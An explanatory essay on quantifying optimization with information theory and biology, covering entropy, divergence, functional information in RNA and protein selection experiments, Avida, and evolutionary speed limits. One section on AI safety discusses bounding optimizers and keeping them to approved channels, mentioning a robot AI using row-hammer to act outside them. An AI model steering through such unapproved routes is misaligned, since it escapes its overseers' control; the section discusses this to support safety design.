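# Measuring optimization with tools from biology and information theory

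## What a measure of optimization needs

Optimization, in its broad sense, is any process that pushes the world towards a narrow range of outcomes. A thermostat holds a room near 20 degrees, natural selection fills a population with enzymes that work, and a good chess program repeatedly ends its games in won positions. Chance alone would seldom produce such results, but these processes produce them consistently. Mathematicians and computer scientists also use the word more narrowly, for finding the input that makes some function as large or as small as possible. The broad sense includes physical processes that contain no function or program.

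Researchers in several fields have tried to measure optimization. Biologists measure how rare a working molecule is among all molecules of its length. Information theorists measure how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, researchers speak of "bits of optimization". These measures often give different values for the same event, mostly because they use different comparisons.

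Informally, an optimizer reaches improbable outcomes and also keeps going when something disturbs it. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, its basin of attraction, despite perturbations along the way. A building site with its crew qualifies, because the crew will replace a wall that someone removes overnight. A table of moving billiard balls does not, because a nudge to one ball changes where they all come to rest.

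No formal definition of optimization is generally accepted. In *Defining optimization*, Dovetail, a research group that works on the mathematical theory of agents, collects cases that are difficult for a definition to handle. One is a bottle cap, which drastically shrinks the set of places the water can go, though hardly anyone would call it an optimizer. Another is the trick of declaring, after the fact, that whatever happened was exactly the target, which makes every process an extremely good optimizer. Dovetail does not consider this trick a serious challenge, but it expects a good definition to explain what is wrong with it.

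### The sixteen-slot example

The differences between measures are easier to see in an example small enough to work out by hand. A marble starts in one of sixteen slots arranged in a ring and numbered 0 to 15, with each slot equally likely. An agent picks a whole number from 0 to 15, called the shift, and the marble moves that many slots round the ring. For example, a shift of 5 moves a marble from slot 13 past slot 15 to slot 2. The goal is to get the marble into slot 0.

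The perfect agent sees where the marble is and picks the shift that brings it to slot 0. For example, it picks a shift of 3 if the marble is in slot 13, 15 if it is in slot 1, and 0 if it is already in slot 0. The random agent picks its shift with a fair sixteen-sided die, without looking at the marble, so it hits the goal one time in sixteen. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is sighted if it depends on the state of the world, as the perfect agent's does, and blind if it ignores that state, as the random agent's does.

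The outcome space, meaning the set of states the world could end up in, is the sixteen possible final slots. In Flint's terms the basin contains all sixteen slots and the target set contains one. If somebody moves the marble before the perfect agent looks, the marble still ends in slot 0. (If somebody moves it afterwards, it stays wherever they put it, because the agent acts only once. The example is a rather thin case of robustness.)

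### Baseline, ordering and place

Quantifying optimization first requires a baseline, which is the probability distribution over outcomes, or over actions, that would hold without the optimizer. The marble has two natural baselines, one where nobody touches it and one where the random agent shifts it. They happen to agree, since every slot is equally likely in both cases.

That agreement is accidental. Suppose the marble started in slot 0 nine times out of ten. It would end up in the goal 90% of the time if left alone, and about 6% of the time after a random shift. An agent that always chose a shift of 0 would look no better than the do-nothing baseline but highly skilled against the random one. The right baseline depends on what one wants to know, and the physics of the ring does not settle that.

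With a poor choice of comparison, a measure can also count luck as control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) requires a measure of an agent's power to assume no probability distribution over goals, register steering rather than luck, have a meaningful zero and one, and support an index of how much power someone has lost. By that standard, the paper faults POWER, a measure Turner and colleagues proposed in 2021 that averages the best reward an agent could get across many possible reward functions. An agent that receives high reward whatever it does scores high on POWER even though it steers nothing.

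The next choice is what counts as better. An ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better without giving them numbers. A utility function gives each outcome a number, so it also shows how much better one outcome is than another, although its scale and zero point are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Even the marble example has more than one reasonable ordering. The simplest ranks slot 0 first and leaves the other fifteen tied, while a finer one ranks slots higher the closer they are to slot 0. An agent that always leaves the marble in slot 1 fails completely under the simplest ordering but comes very close to the best result under the finer one.

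An ordering is enough to tell whether a system's path is climbing. Comparing how strongly two paths climb typically requires something more, such as a probability measure or a utility function, as Dovetail points out in *Order-theoretic optimization*. Optimization power, a measure proposed by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses probability. It measures how unlikely an outcome at least as good as the actual one was under the baseline. The ordering also has to rank every pair. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* finds that ranking by dominance alone leaves many pairs incomparable, so it cannot by itself yield a single number.

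Some measures don't need an ordering. Empowerment, which *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes as the channel capacity from an agent's actions to the future state of its sensors, doesn't require a goal. As a result, a high score doesn't indicate whether the agent can get anything it wants.

A measure of optimization must also specify where to measure, and the marble example shows that the agent's actions alone are not enough. The marble is equally likely to start anywhere, so the perfect agent uses each of the sixteen shifts equally often, and so does the random agent. Someone who saw only a long list of shifts could not tell the two agents apart.

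The final slots distinguish the two agents, but they don't show whether an agent caused the result. A strong magnet under slot 0 would produce the same record as the perfect agent, even if the agent did nothing. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the link, meaning how the shift depends on the marble's starting position and how the final slot depends on the shift. Learning this usually takes experiments or a model of the system, not just a record of outcomes. It also requires a boundary between agent and world, which not every system has. Flint gives the example of a tree, which grows towards a predictable form although no part of it is optimizing another part.

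### Entropy, divergence and information

Nearly all the measures are in bits, and they use a few quantities, most of which go back to Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). The most basic is the information an outcome carries, which is log₂(1/p) bits for an outcome of probability p. *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) describes each bit as ruling out half of the probability. Heads on a fair coin carries 1 bit, and a six on a fair die carries log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

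**Entropy** is the average of this over all outcomes, and so the average uncertainty before one looks:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die 2.58 bits. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. The marble is equally likely to start in any of 16 slots, so its starting slot has an entropy of log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Shannon proved that, up to the choice of unit, no other formula satisfies three modest conditions. The measure should vary continuously with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely options, and stay the same when one splits a choice into stages. He put little weight on the proof and thought the real justification for the definitions was their consequences.

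**KL divergence** (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one distribution, P, departs from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x))

Let P be the bent coin and Q a fair one. Then D(P‖Q) is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. In *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, the physicist Edward Witten (2018) explains this number by imagining someone who wrongly believes the coin is fair. Over a large number of tosses N, the probability of the observed counts under that belief shrinks roughly as 2 to the power −0.53N, so it halves about every two tosses.

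The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It also depends on their order, and swapping the coins changes it to 0.74 bits. The difference can be much larger. A die that always shows six diverges from a fair die by 2.58 bits, but a fair die diverges infinitely from the always-six die because it can land on faces that have zero probability on the other. Anyone who measures an optimizer's effect as a divergence from a baseline therefore has to specify which distribution comes first, and should avoid a baseline that gives zero probability to things that happen.

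**Mutual information** is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another. It needs one more quantity, the conditional entropy H(X|Y), which is the average uncertainty left in X once Y is known:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. Roll a die and tell a friend only whether the result is odd or even. The friend's uncertainty falls from 2.58 bits to log₂ 3, about 1.58, because three faces remain. The mutual information between the face and its parity is 1 bit. The quantity is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when the variables are independent. Witten also derives it as a KL divergence, the distance between the true joint distribution and the one that would hold if the variables had nothing to do with each other. On the ring, the perfect agent's shift gives away the marble's starting slot exactly, so shift and start share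 all 4 bits; the random agent's shift shares none with it.

**Conditional mutual information** asks the same question when a third variable is already known:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) + H(Y|Z) − H(X,Y|Z)

Learning a third variable can increase or decrease the information X gives about Y. *Anatomy of a Bit* (James, Ellison and Crutchfield, 2011) gives an example of an increase, with two fair coins, X and Y, and a third variable Z that records whether they differ. The coins are independent, so I(X;Y) = 0. But once Z is known, either coin determines the other, so I(X;Y|Z) = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Information can also decrease. If two people copy down the same coin toss, their notes share 1 bit, but they share none once the toss is known. This matters for measuring influence because the ring has the same structure as the two-coin example, with sixteen values instead of two. The start and shift together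 determine the final slot, so the shift's apparent effect depends on whether one takes the start into account.

**Channel capacity** is the most mutual information that any choice of inputs can create between a channel's input and its output:

C = max I(X;Y), over all distributions p(x) of the input

A channel is anything that turns inputs into outputs with fixed probabilities. Shannon's example is a line that carries the results of fair coin tosses and garbles one in a hundred. Each toss carries one bit, but the line delivers only 0.919 bits per toss, because the receiver doesn't know which results are wrong and is left with 0.081 bits of uncertainty about each. Subtracting the error rate instead would give 0.99 bits, but the same method would credit a line of pure noise with half a bit, since half its output is right by chance. The line garbles heads and tails equally often, so fair tosses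 are its best input and 0.919 bits per toss is its capacity. Shannon proved that suitable coding can carry messages at any rate below capacity with as few errors as one likes, and that no coding can do this at a rate above capacity.

Now suppose the sender transmits "heads" every time. The mutual information drops to zero, but the capacity stays at 0.919 because it depends only on the line. Similarly, an agent's actual influence can differ from its potential influence.

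### Two properties worth a number

Much of the interest in these measures comes from AI safety, where people want to guarantee one of two things about a powerful system.

Bounded optimization means that a system steers outcomes no more strongly than a set limit. For the marble, the limit might be that the agent reaches slot 0 at most one time in four. One reason to want such a limit is that designers rarely manage to write down exactly what they want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) analyses an agent that maximizes a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for the true one. Unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits about the true reward, a sufficiently capable maximizer causes a catastrophe and would do better to act without the proxy. But if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough, maximizing the same flawed proxy improves on the status quo.

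The mathematics allows for a useful middle range of optimization strength. In the paper's model, the theorist sets that strength as a parameter, but keeping a real system within the range would require measuring it.

*Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 post from the research organisation Convergence Analysis, addresses the more practical concern that for some systems nobody can justify any upper limit on capability that would rule out catastrophe. It proposes describing each system by how tightly its effects are bounded and how readily people can interrupt them, with separate values inside and outside the system's intended domain.

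Channel-restricted optimization means that a system steers outcomes only through approved routes. The marble agent may choose any shift, and use it perfectly, but it may not tilt the table or bribe the person who records the final slot. Donald Hobson, in a short post on the AI Alignment Forum, compares this to water flowing through pipes without leaking. An AI in a robot body could act through its wires and motors, which people built to carry its decisions. It could not use row-hammer, which corrupts computer memory through electrical interference between neighbouring cells and works only by an accident of physics.

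Dovetail's *Domain-limited optimization* compares domain-limited optimization to electricity in wires. The energy would be dangerous elsewhere, but engineers understand the system well enough to know that it will stay in the wires. The group hypothesizes that people could safely build very powerful optimizers in this way, instead of having to make them weak.

A measure of optimization should show how much of the steering goes through each route, so that we can judge whether the amount outside the approved routes is small enough to ignore. A yes-or-no test would be of little use, because almost every system has some effect along almost every route. A robot's motors, for example, warm the air, and its processor loads the power supply. Hobson wanted a notion of "optimization here" as mathematically solid as the existing notion of "information here".

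## Functional information: how rare a working configuration is

One of the simplest measures in bits comes from biochemistry. RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA, is a chain of units called nucleotides, which come in four kinds. A chain of 100 nucleotides can have any of 4¹⁰⁰ sequences, but only a tiny share can do a given job, such as binding a certain molecule or speeding up a certain reaction. In 2003 the biochemist Jack Szostak proposed scoring a working molecule by how small that share is, and called the score functional information. *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (Hazen et al., 2007) extended the score to any system whose parts can combine in an enormous number of ways.

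Older measures of information take no account of whether a molecule works. If all sequences of 100 nucleotides are equally likely, each one carries 200 bits of Shannon information, even if it is useless. Shannon's theory deals with how accurately a message arrives, whatever the message means. *Bacteria as computers making computers* points out that this suits DNA copying, because cells copy a sequence regardless of what it does. But Koonin (2016), in *The meaning of biological information*, calls what makes a gene useful "effectively orthogonal to Shannon entropy".

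Algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given sequence, has a similar drawback. It is highest for patternless sequences, nearly all of which do nothing. One wrong nucleotide can ruin a molecule and leave its algorithmic complexity almost unchanged. Like Shannon's measure, algorithmic complexity also doesn't account for the other sequences that would do the same job, of which there can be a great many.

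### The definition

Functional information starts from a function and a degree of function, E, which is a number for how well a configuration performs it. For an enzyme, E might be how many times faster a reaction runs with the enzyme than without it. The formula is

I(E) = −log₂ F(E) = −log₂ (M(E)/N)

N is the number of possible configurations, such as all RNA sequences of a given length. M(E) is the number that perform the function at least as well as the threshold E, by any mechanism, and F(E) is the working fraction, M(E)/N. If one configuration in 1,024 reaches the threshold, the functional information is 10 bits.

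The lowest threshold admits every configuration and so gives 0 bits. The maximum is log₂ N, which occurs when a single configuration outperforms all the others. If nothing in the system can perform the function, M is zero and the functional information is undefined, however intricate the system is. The scale of E makes no difference as long as the ranking stays the same. For example, biochemists can record an enzyme's strength as a reaction rate or as a drop in activation energy, and the same molecules pass the corresponding threshold. Calculating functional information therefore requires only a ranking of the configurations and a baseline, which usually treats them all as equally likely.

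On the ring of sixteen slots, one slot in sixteen is the goal, so a marble in slot 0 has log₂ 16 = 4 bits of functional information. Under the finer ordering, which ranks slots by their distance from slot 0, a marble in slot 1 also earns something. Three slots (15, 0 and 1) are at least that close, which gives log₂(16/3), or about 2.4 bits. Slot 8, the farthest away, gets 0. (Yudkowsky's optimization power applies the same formula to preferences over outcomes.)

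The random agent also scores 4 bits whenever it happens to hit slot 0, and so does the magnet under the table. Functional information compares where the marble is with everywhere it could have been, regardless of how it got there.

Hazen and colleagues give a more everyday example, a ten-letter message meant to bring the fire department to the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. The degree of function is the probability that the department understands and responds. FIREONMAIN would probably work, and so might a version with a typing error. They guess that about 1,000 strings would bring a rapid response to roughly the right place. There are 26¹⁰ strings of ten letters, so the functional information is about 37 bits (the paper prints 36), out of a possible 47. A lower threshold would include vaguer messages such as FIREHELPME, which would increase M and reduce the number of bits. The result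 depends on the guess of 1,000, and replacing it with a measurement would require testing how fire departments respond to a very large number of strings.

### Measurements on proteins and RNA

Molecules are easier to test in bulk. In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Szostak tested how common working proteins are among random ones. *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* (Brem, 2001) describes the experiment. They made about 10¹² random proteins, each a chain of 80 amino acids, and attached each one to the messenger RNA that encoded it, so that they could copy and read the RNA of any protein they selected. They passed the library over a column carrying ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells, then copied what stuck and repeated the process. After eight rounds, 6.2% of the library bound to the column, and none of the binders they examined resembled any known protein. Smith, Rosenow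 and colleagues (2007), in *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein*, count four independent families among them.

Keefe and Szostak estimated that about one random protein in 10¹¹ binds ATP, which is about 37 bits. Brem cautions that the early binders seemed to use the attached RNA to hold on to ATP, so 10¹¹ proteins on their own might not include even one that binds. Such errors look small on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of ten is only 3.3 bits. A more serious limitation is that the experiment tested a single, fairly undemanding activity. Brem reports the estimate as applying to any given biological activity, but proteins that catalyse a difficult reaction could be far rarer than proteins that only bind a molecule.

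Even so, 37 bits is a small part of the 346 bits needed to specify a chain of 80 amino acids completely. There are about 10¹⁰⁴ such chains, so if one in 10¹¹ binds ATP, about 10⁹³ of them do.

A second set of experiments measured how the number of bits grows as the task gets harder. The task was binding GTP, a close relative of ATP, and the molecules were aptamers, which are RNA molecules that bind a chosen target. *In Vitro Selection of Functional Oligonucleotides and the Origins of Biochemical Activity* (Carothers and Szostak, 2006) describes the starting library of 5 × 10¹⁴ molecules. Half were entirely random. The other half had 26 random nucleotides on either side of a fixed hairpin, a stretch of RNA that folds back and pairs with itself. Selection for strong binding to GTP yielded eleven different kinds of aptamer. Their dissociation constants, which are lower for tighter binding, ranged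 nearly 900-fold, from 8 micromolar down to 9 nanomolar.

The researchers then made variants of each aptamer, selected those that still worked and looked at which positions could change. A position contributes 2 bits if it must hold one particular nucleotide and none if it can hold any. Carothers, Oestreich and colleagues (2004), in *Informational Complexity and Functional Activity of RNA Structures*, found that each tenfold improvement in binding requires about 10 more bits, equivalent to fixing five more nucleotides. This makes the structure about 1,000 times rarer among random sequences. They saw a similar relationship in a pair of RNA enzymes that join strands.

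Counting the bits took some judgment in paired regions, where a change to one nucleotide may do no harm if its partner changes too. *RNACompress* reports that the team needed three complicated methods for these regions. It uses the compressed size of the folded structure instead and gets results consistent with theirs. Compressed size is a practical stand-in for algorithmic complexity, so algorithmic complexity is apparently of some use here, provided one applies it to the fold of a molecule already known to work.

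What the extra bits pay for is a little surprising. One might expect a tighter binder to touch its target in more places. Carothers, Davis and colleagues, in *Solution structure of an informationally complex high-affinity RNA aptamer to GTP*, compared a GTP aptamer of about 45 bits with an ATP aptamer of about 35 bits that binds 80 times more weakly. Both hold their targets in nearly the same way. The GTP aptamer has many more internal contacts, which keep it folded in the right shape. (At 10 bits per tenfold improvement, an 80-fold difference should cost 19 bits, almost twice the observed gap. But these two molecules bind different targets, and the rule comes from molecules that all bind the same one.)

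These figures give the rarity of one particular structure, whereas the definition counts every configuration that performs the function, so the two can differ a lot. Carothers and Szostak note that several of the eleven aptamers need so many bits that they should almost certainly have been missing from the library. Their explanation is that a very large number of different complex structures can bind GTP tightly, so a few will turn up even though any particular one is unlikely to. The functional information of tight GTP binding must then be lower than the bit count of any single aptamer that binds it tightly.

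### Steps in the curve

Computer programs allow a cleaner test because a machine can generate and run millions of them. Hazen and colleagues used Avida, an artificial life platform whose organisms are short programs written in 26 possible instructions. They generated 10 million random programs of 300 instructions, without letting any evolve, and counted how often each one carried out a given logical operation. Only about one random program in 1,000 could do any logic or arithmetic, and programs of four instructions or fewer never could.

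A plot of functional information against degree of function was mostly continuous, with gaps where the curve jumped. Some gaps, such as those just above 48 and 58, appeared every time the team repeated the experiment. Others, above 73, came from a few exceptional programs and shifted from one sample to the next. For addition, the first large gap came at 19 executions in programs of 100 instructions and at 69 in programs of 500.

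Hazen and colleagues suggest that the programs fall into separate families, or "islands", which solve the problem in unrelated ways. Subtraction in Avida, for instance, has one solution that takes five instructions and an unrelated one that takes ten. Each family has a best possible performance, and when the threshold passes that level, the whole family drops out of the count at once, producing a step in the curve. For comparison, they scored random strings of 100 digits by the number of 1s, a task with no separate families, and got a smooth curve. The data on GTP aptamers may show similar steps, but eleven molecules are too few to tell. Hazen and colleagues leave open whether the steps are general or specific to Avida.

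### A proposed law of nature

In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023) propose as a law of nature that the functional information of a system will increase if many different configurations of the system undergo selection for one or more functions. They intend to add it to the classical laws of motion, gravity, electromagnetism and thermodynamics. Like the second law of thermodynamics, it would distinguish the past from the future.

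The law applies under three conditions. The system has many parts that can combine in a huge number of ways, some process keeps producing new combinations, and some combinations last longer than others because of what they do. Wong and colleagues argue that stars, minerals and living things all qualify. Stars forge new atomic nuclei, and the stable ones remain. Planets turn a few early minerals into thousands. "Function" is very broad here, and for a crystal it means not falling apart. Functional information can stop increasing, as it does for minerals if a planet freezes, and a function that is no longer under selection may decline.

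They say functional information can rise when the degree of function goes up or when the space of possible configurations grows. The first is nearly true by definition. Raising the threshold can never let more configurations through, so if selection improves the degree of function in a fixed space, functional information cannot fall. A larger space raises functional information only if the new configurations succeed less often than the old ones. In the fire department example, Hazen and colleagues note that the share of effective strings grows with length until about 20 letters, so over that range a larger space means fewer bits for the same response. The part of the law that could turn out to be false is the claim that selection of this kind operates throughout nature and keeps improving function.

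One objection is that function depends on context, which seems an odd basis for a physical law. An enzyme has plenty of functional information for the reaction it speeds up and little or none for most others. Wong and colleagues reply that scientists can specify both the function and its surroundings objectively, and they expect to extend the equation to include the environment. That is a fair answer to the charge of subjectivity, because the working fraction is a matter of fact once someone has named the function. But the choice of function remains open, and a system can gain functional information for one function while losing it for another. The law as stated covers only the functions under selection and has no rule for adding up functional information across the others.

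The other objection is that hardly anyone can calculate functional information. Wong and colleagues largely agree. They say the analysis is not currently feasible for most complex evolving systems, because there are too many configurations and there is generally no way to know whether an undiscovered one would work as well or better. They respond that one can sometimes tell that functional information has risen without knowing its value.

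Their test case is Titan, Saturn's largest moon, which has a thick atmosphere of nitrogen and methane. Sunlight breaks up the methane and releases hydrogen, and measurements by the *Cassini* and *Huygens* spacecraft indicate that something at the surface removes hydrogen from the air. Wong and colleagues suggest that acetylene on the surface may have formed graphene, a sheet of carbon that stores hydrogen well. The stored hydrogen could react to make new methane, which would help the atmosphere last. NASA's *Dragonfly* mission may be able to detect graphene there.

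Finding graphene on Titan would only weakly support the law. Chemists have grown graphene from acetylene on suitable surfaces, so it might form there for ordinary chemical reasons, whether or not it helps the atmosphere. A convincing test would have to show that graphene is there *because* it stores hydrogen. Its absence would not refute the law either, since one could conclude that the conditions for selection did not hold.

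### How far counting can go

The number of configurations that can be tested limits direct measurement of the working fraction. The largest RNA libraries that laboratories typically make contain about 10¹⁶ sequences, so searching one can find functions of up to roughly 53 bits. Protein libraries of 10¹³ sequences reach about 43 bits, and the Avida samples of 10 million programs reach only 23. By comparison, specifying an RNA of 74 nucleotides, the length of a small transfer RNA, takes 148 bits, and specifying an Avida program of 300 instructions takes 1,410. A search that finds nothing shows only that the function is rarer than the search could detect.

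Even after finding one solution, researchers may have missed unrelated ones, and each one they miss makes M too small and the functional information too large. Koonin describes an alternative that needs no random library: aligning related sequences from many organisms to find the positions that evolution has preserved. But this method covers only sequences descended from ones that already worked, so it cannot count solutions that never arose in nature.

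Functional information also depends on the pool in which one counts. Six of the seven tightest GTP aptamers came from the half of the library with the ready-made hairpin. Carothers and Szostak estimate that the hairpin made highly active aptamers 250 to 1,000 times easier to find, so the same molecules have 8 to 10 fewer bits of functional information when counted in the designed pool. The choice of amino acids matters too. *Comparison of the Frequency of Functional SH3 Domains* randomised part of a small protein module using two different sets of amino acids. The share of working modules rose after three rounds of selection from one library but had not risen after five from the other.

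Even if every sequence in a pool is equally likely, the shapes they fold into may not be. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* describes this for RNA, where the distribution is very unequal and strongly biased towards simple shapes. A simple fold can therefore be a small fraction of the possible shapes even though a large fraction of sequences produce it. Hazen and colleagues allow for configurations of unequal probability, and the calculation is easy once someone supplies the probabilities, but choosing them is the same baseline problem as in the marble example.

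### Rarity is not difficulty

People have often used the rarity of working molecules as an argument against evolution, or at least a puzzle for it. Inference, a review of science, recounts a calculation by a writer named Salisbury about a protein of 300 amino acids. Its gene would have about 1,000 nucleotides, which allows some 10⁶⁰⁰ sequences. Even assuming that a great many of these sequences would work, Salisbury put the chance of such an enzyme arising spontaneously at 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰, or about 1,660 bits.

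This calculation treats evolution as a series of independent random draws. In such draws, rarity determines difficulty, because a function of I bits takes about 2^I tries to find. Functional information is therefore useful for planning the first round of a selection experiment. But when a search builds on what it has already found, difficulty can be unrelated to rarity.

Functional information at a given threshold depends only on the fraction of sequences that reach it, not on which sequences are neighbours or whether the steps between them improve the function. Suppose a function requires one exact sequence of 50 nucleotides, and no other sequence works even slightly. Its functional information is 100 bits, and a random search needs about 10³⁰ draws. Now suppose every correct nucleotide improves the function a little. A chemist could start from any sequence, try the three alternatives at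 each position, keep whatever helped, and finish in at most 150 trials. The best sequence is as rare as before, so its functional information is still 100 bits.

Real molecules often have close variants that work better. The best protein from Keefe and Szostak's work needed a high concentration of ATP to stay folded. Smith and colleagues mutated it at about 3.5% of its positions and selected for variants that still bound ATP in a chemical that unfolds proteins. After five rounds, two mutations dominated. Together they raised the temperature at which half the protein unfolds from 57.5 to 79.5 degrees Celsius, and one of them accounted for most of the gain. A researcher quoted in ASBMB's *Close to a miracle* says that once an enzyme has some weak activity, random mutation and selection can improve it by several orders of magnitude.

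The same holds in Avida. Carnegie Science's *Complexity* reports that researchers started with a highly functional program of 300 instructions and tried all 7,500 single changes. To their surprise, the great majority made no difference and a few improved it. Harmless changes help a search because they let it reach configurations that further changes can improve.

Sequences with different functions can also be close to each other. Carothers and Szostak mention that three mutations converted an aptamer for the amino acid citrulline into one for another amino acid, arginine. In *Evolution of aptamers with a new specificity and new secondary structures*, researchers changed about 15% of the positions in an ATP aptamer and found variants that bound a different target, though they folded differently. Attempts to design such a conversion from the structure had failed.

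A search can also find parts separately and then combine them. If a function needs two parts that each occur once in 2²⁵ random sequences, getting both in a single draw takes about 10¹⁵ tries, while finding them separately takes about 67 million. In *Gauger and Mercer*, a thread on the Peaceful Science forum, one reply makes this point against a figure of 10⁻⁴⁹ for the rarity of a protein function, and adds that there are a vast number of possible functions that evolution could find. Searching separately saves tries only if something preserves the first part until the second appears, which happens easily if the first part is already useful for something else.

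This does not show that rare functions are always easy to reach. Carothers and Szostak describe an attempt to find RNA enzymes that use ATP by starting with a library built around an ATP aptamer. The aptamer already held ATP with the relevant end exposed, which seemed an obvious head start, but the library did no better than a completely random one. They conclude that it is very difficult to predict whether a new function can evolve from an existing structure. Salisbury's number does not help answer that question. Even a small number of bits would not guarantee that a search reaches the function, because a search that accepts only improvements can get stuck on a mediocre solution while better ones are common elsewhere.

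### Fixing the function first

The calculation depends on naming the function before looking at the result. Otherwise, one could take any random 100-nucleotide RNA, define its function as having exactly that sequence, and assign it the maximum of 200 bits. Dovetail's list of hard cases includes this trick of treating whatever happened as the target. The selection experiments avoid it because the researchers chose ATP or GTP before they made the library, then used the column to test every molecule in the same way.

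In natural history it is harder to choose the function before seeing the outcome, because the observer arrives afterward. Wong and colleagues cite evidence that feathers may have provided warmth and display before they helped animals fly. Few arrangements of skin and protein make a good wing, so the functional information calculated for flight would be high, but for much of that history selection may have been for something else. A fair estimate of how surprising the result was would also have to count the other useful things such structures might have become, and nobody has a list of those.

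## How many bits natural selection can add per generation

Functional information describes a finished molecule without measuring the search that found it. Population geneticists have measured the search by asking how far one generation of births and deaths can shift a population. In this approach, selection is the optimizer, its output is the change in the frequencies of types, and the baseline is the population just before selection.

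Suppose type g makes up a share p(g) of the population, and its members leave w(g) times the average number of offspring. Its share after selection is p(g)w(g), and the KL divergence of the population after selection from the population before it is

D = Σ p(g) w(g) log₂ w(g)

If only the fitter half breeds, and all breeders do equally well, the types in that half double their share, so w is 2 for them and 0 for the rest, and D is 1 bit. Luck in who survives lowers D. If three quarters of the fitter half and one quarter of the less fit half survive, w is 1.5 for the fitter half and 0.5 for the other, and selection adds only 0.19 bits, though just as many animals die.

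Now take a population spread evenly over sixteen types, ranked from best to worst. One round of halving leaves eight types, and further rounds leave four, two and one. The four rounds add 4 bits in all, the same number as for a marble in slot 0. No way of culling half the population is faster, because a type's share can at most double in a round and the best type has to go from 1/16 to 1. (This assumes that offspring are copies of their parents, which is false for species that reproduce sexually.)

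The limit is higher when a smaller fraction of offspring survive to breed. In his 2007 post *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky gives a hypothetical case in which only 2 of every 16 children survive to breed, which is one in eight, or 3 bits. For mammals, he estimates roughly 1 bit per generation, shared among all the genetic variants under selection.

### Kimura and the cost of fixing a gene

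The geneticist Motoo Kimura was one of the first to treat selection as a way of obtaining information about the environment, according to *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory*. Kimura's calculation starts from the cost of carrying a gene to fixation, the point where every member of the population has it. While a better gene is spreading, the population's average fitness is lower than it would be if everyone carried the gene. Geneticists call this shortfall the substitutional load, and the cost is the total load over all the generations until fixation.

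In the simplest model, the total depends only on how rare the gene was at the start. Let p be its frequency, p₀ its starting frequency and s its advantage. The load in each generation is about s(1−p), and the frequency rises by sp(1−p) per generation. The blog *Fruit of Preterition* sets out the sum:

C = ∫ s(1−p) / (sp(1−p)) dp = ∫ dp/p = −ln p₀, with p running from p₀ to 1

The advantage s cancels. Strong selection imposes a heavy load for a few generations, and weak selection a light load for many.

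Kimura's *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961) defines genetic information as minus the logarithm of the probability of a result occurring by chance. Without a selective advantage, a gene would drift to fixation with probability p₀, so selection adds log₂(1/p₀) bits by fixing it. This equals the substitution load divided by ln 2, or about 1.44 bits per unit of load.

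Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, estimated the size of the load using the hypothesis that evolution adjusts mutation rates and dominance to keep the total load as small as possible. (Dominance is the degree to which one copy of a gene masks the other.) With J. B. S. Haldane's rate of one gene substitution every 300 generations, this gives a load of 0.199. Dividing by ln 2 (0.693) converts the load to 0.29 bits per generation. Over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian, the total is 1.4 × 10⁸ bits at one generation a year, consistent with Kimura's estimate on the order of 10⁸, or 3 × 10⁷ bits at five years a generation.

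The arithmetic is correct, but it fits badly with the simple formula. At one substitution every 300 generations, 0.29 bits per generation means 86 bits per gene, so p₀ would have to be 2⁻⁸⁶, far less than one copy in any real population. The likely explanation is dominance. In Kimura's model, a single copy of a harmful gene has almost no effect. If the same is true of newly useful genes, the load from spreading one is much larger than −ln p₀. In that case, part of the load adds no information and 0.29 is too high. A gene that started at one copy in a million would carry 20 bits, or 0.07 bits per generation at the same substitution rate.

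### Worden, MacKay and the effect of sex

In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a limit first published in 1995. If a mating pair has N offspring on average, the useful information in a species cannot grow in the long run by more than about log₂(N/2) bits per generation. With four offspring per pair, the limit is about 1 bit per generation.

Worden counts information in observable traits. A species in which everyone has blue eyes has one bit more than a species in which half have blue eyes and half have brown, and halving the spread of body weights also adds a bit. Realistic selection would be much slower than the limit. In one of Worden's examples, a new sense organ takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20%. If it evolves in ten steps of 4 bits, each step needs about 130 generations to spread to half the population, so the rate is 0.03 bits per generation. Worden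 concludes that humans share about 99% of their brain design with other primates.

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay published a model with a far higher limit. In his model, a genome has G sites, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good sites. The population doubles each generation, and then the less fit half dies. MacKay found that the population gains up to about 1 bit per generation if new variation comes only from mutation, and on the order of √G bits if it comes from recombination, the mixing of two parents' genomes. For a genome of 10⁸ bits, roughly Worden's figure for humans, that could mean 10⁴ bits per generation.

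The square root comes from the spread of fitness in the population. In random genomes of 10,000 sites, the number of good sites averages about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. Removing the half with the fewest good sites raises the average by about 40. Repeated culls would soon use up the variation without recombination, which creates new combinations each generation. This keeps the spread fairly wide, so the next cull raises the average by almost as much.

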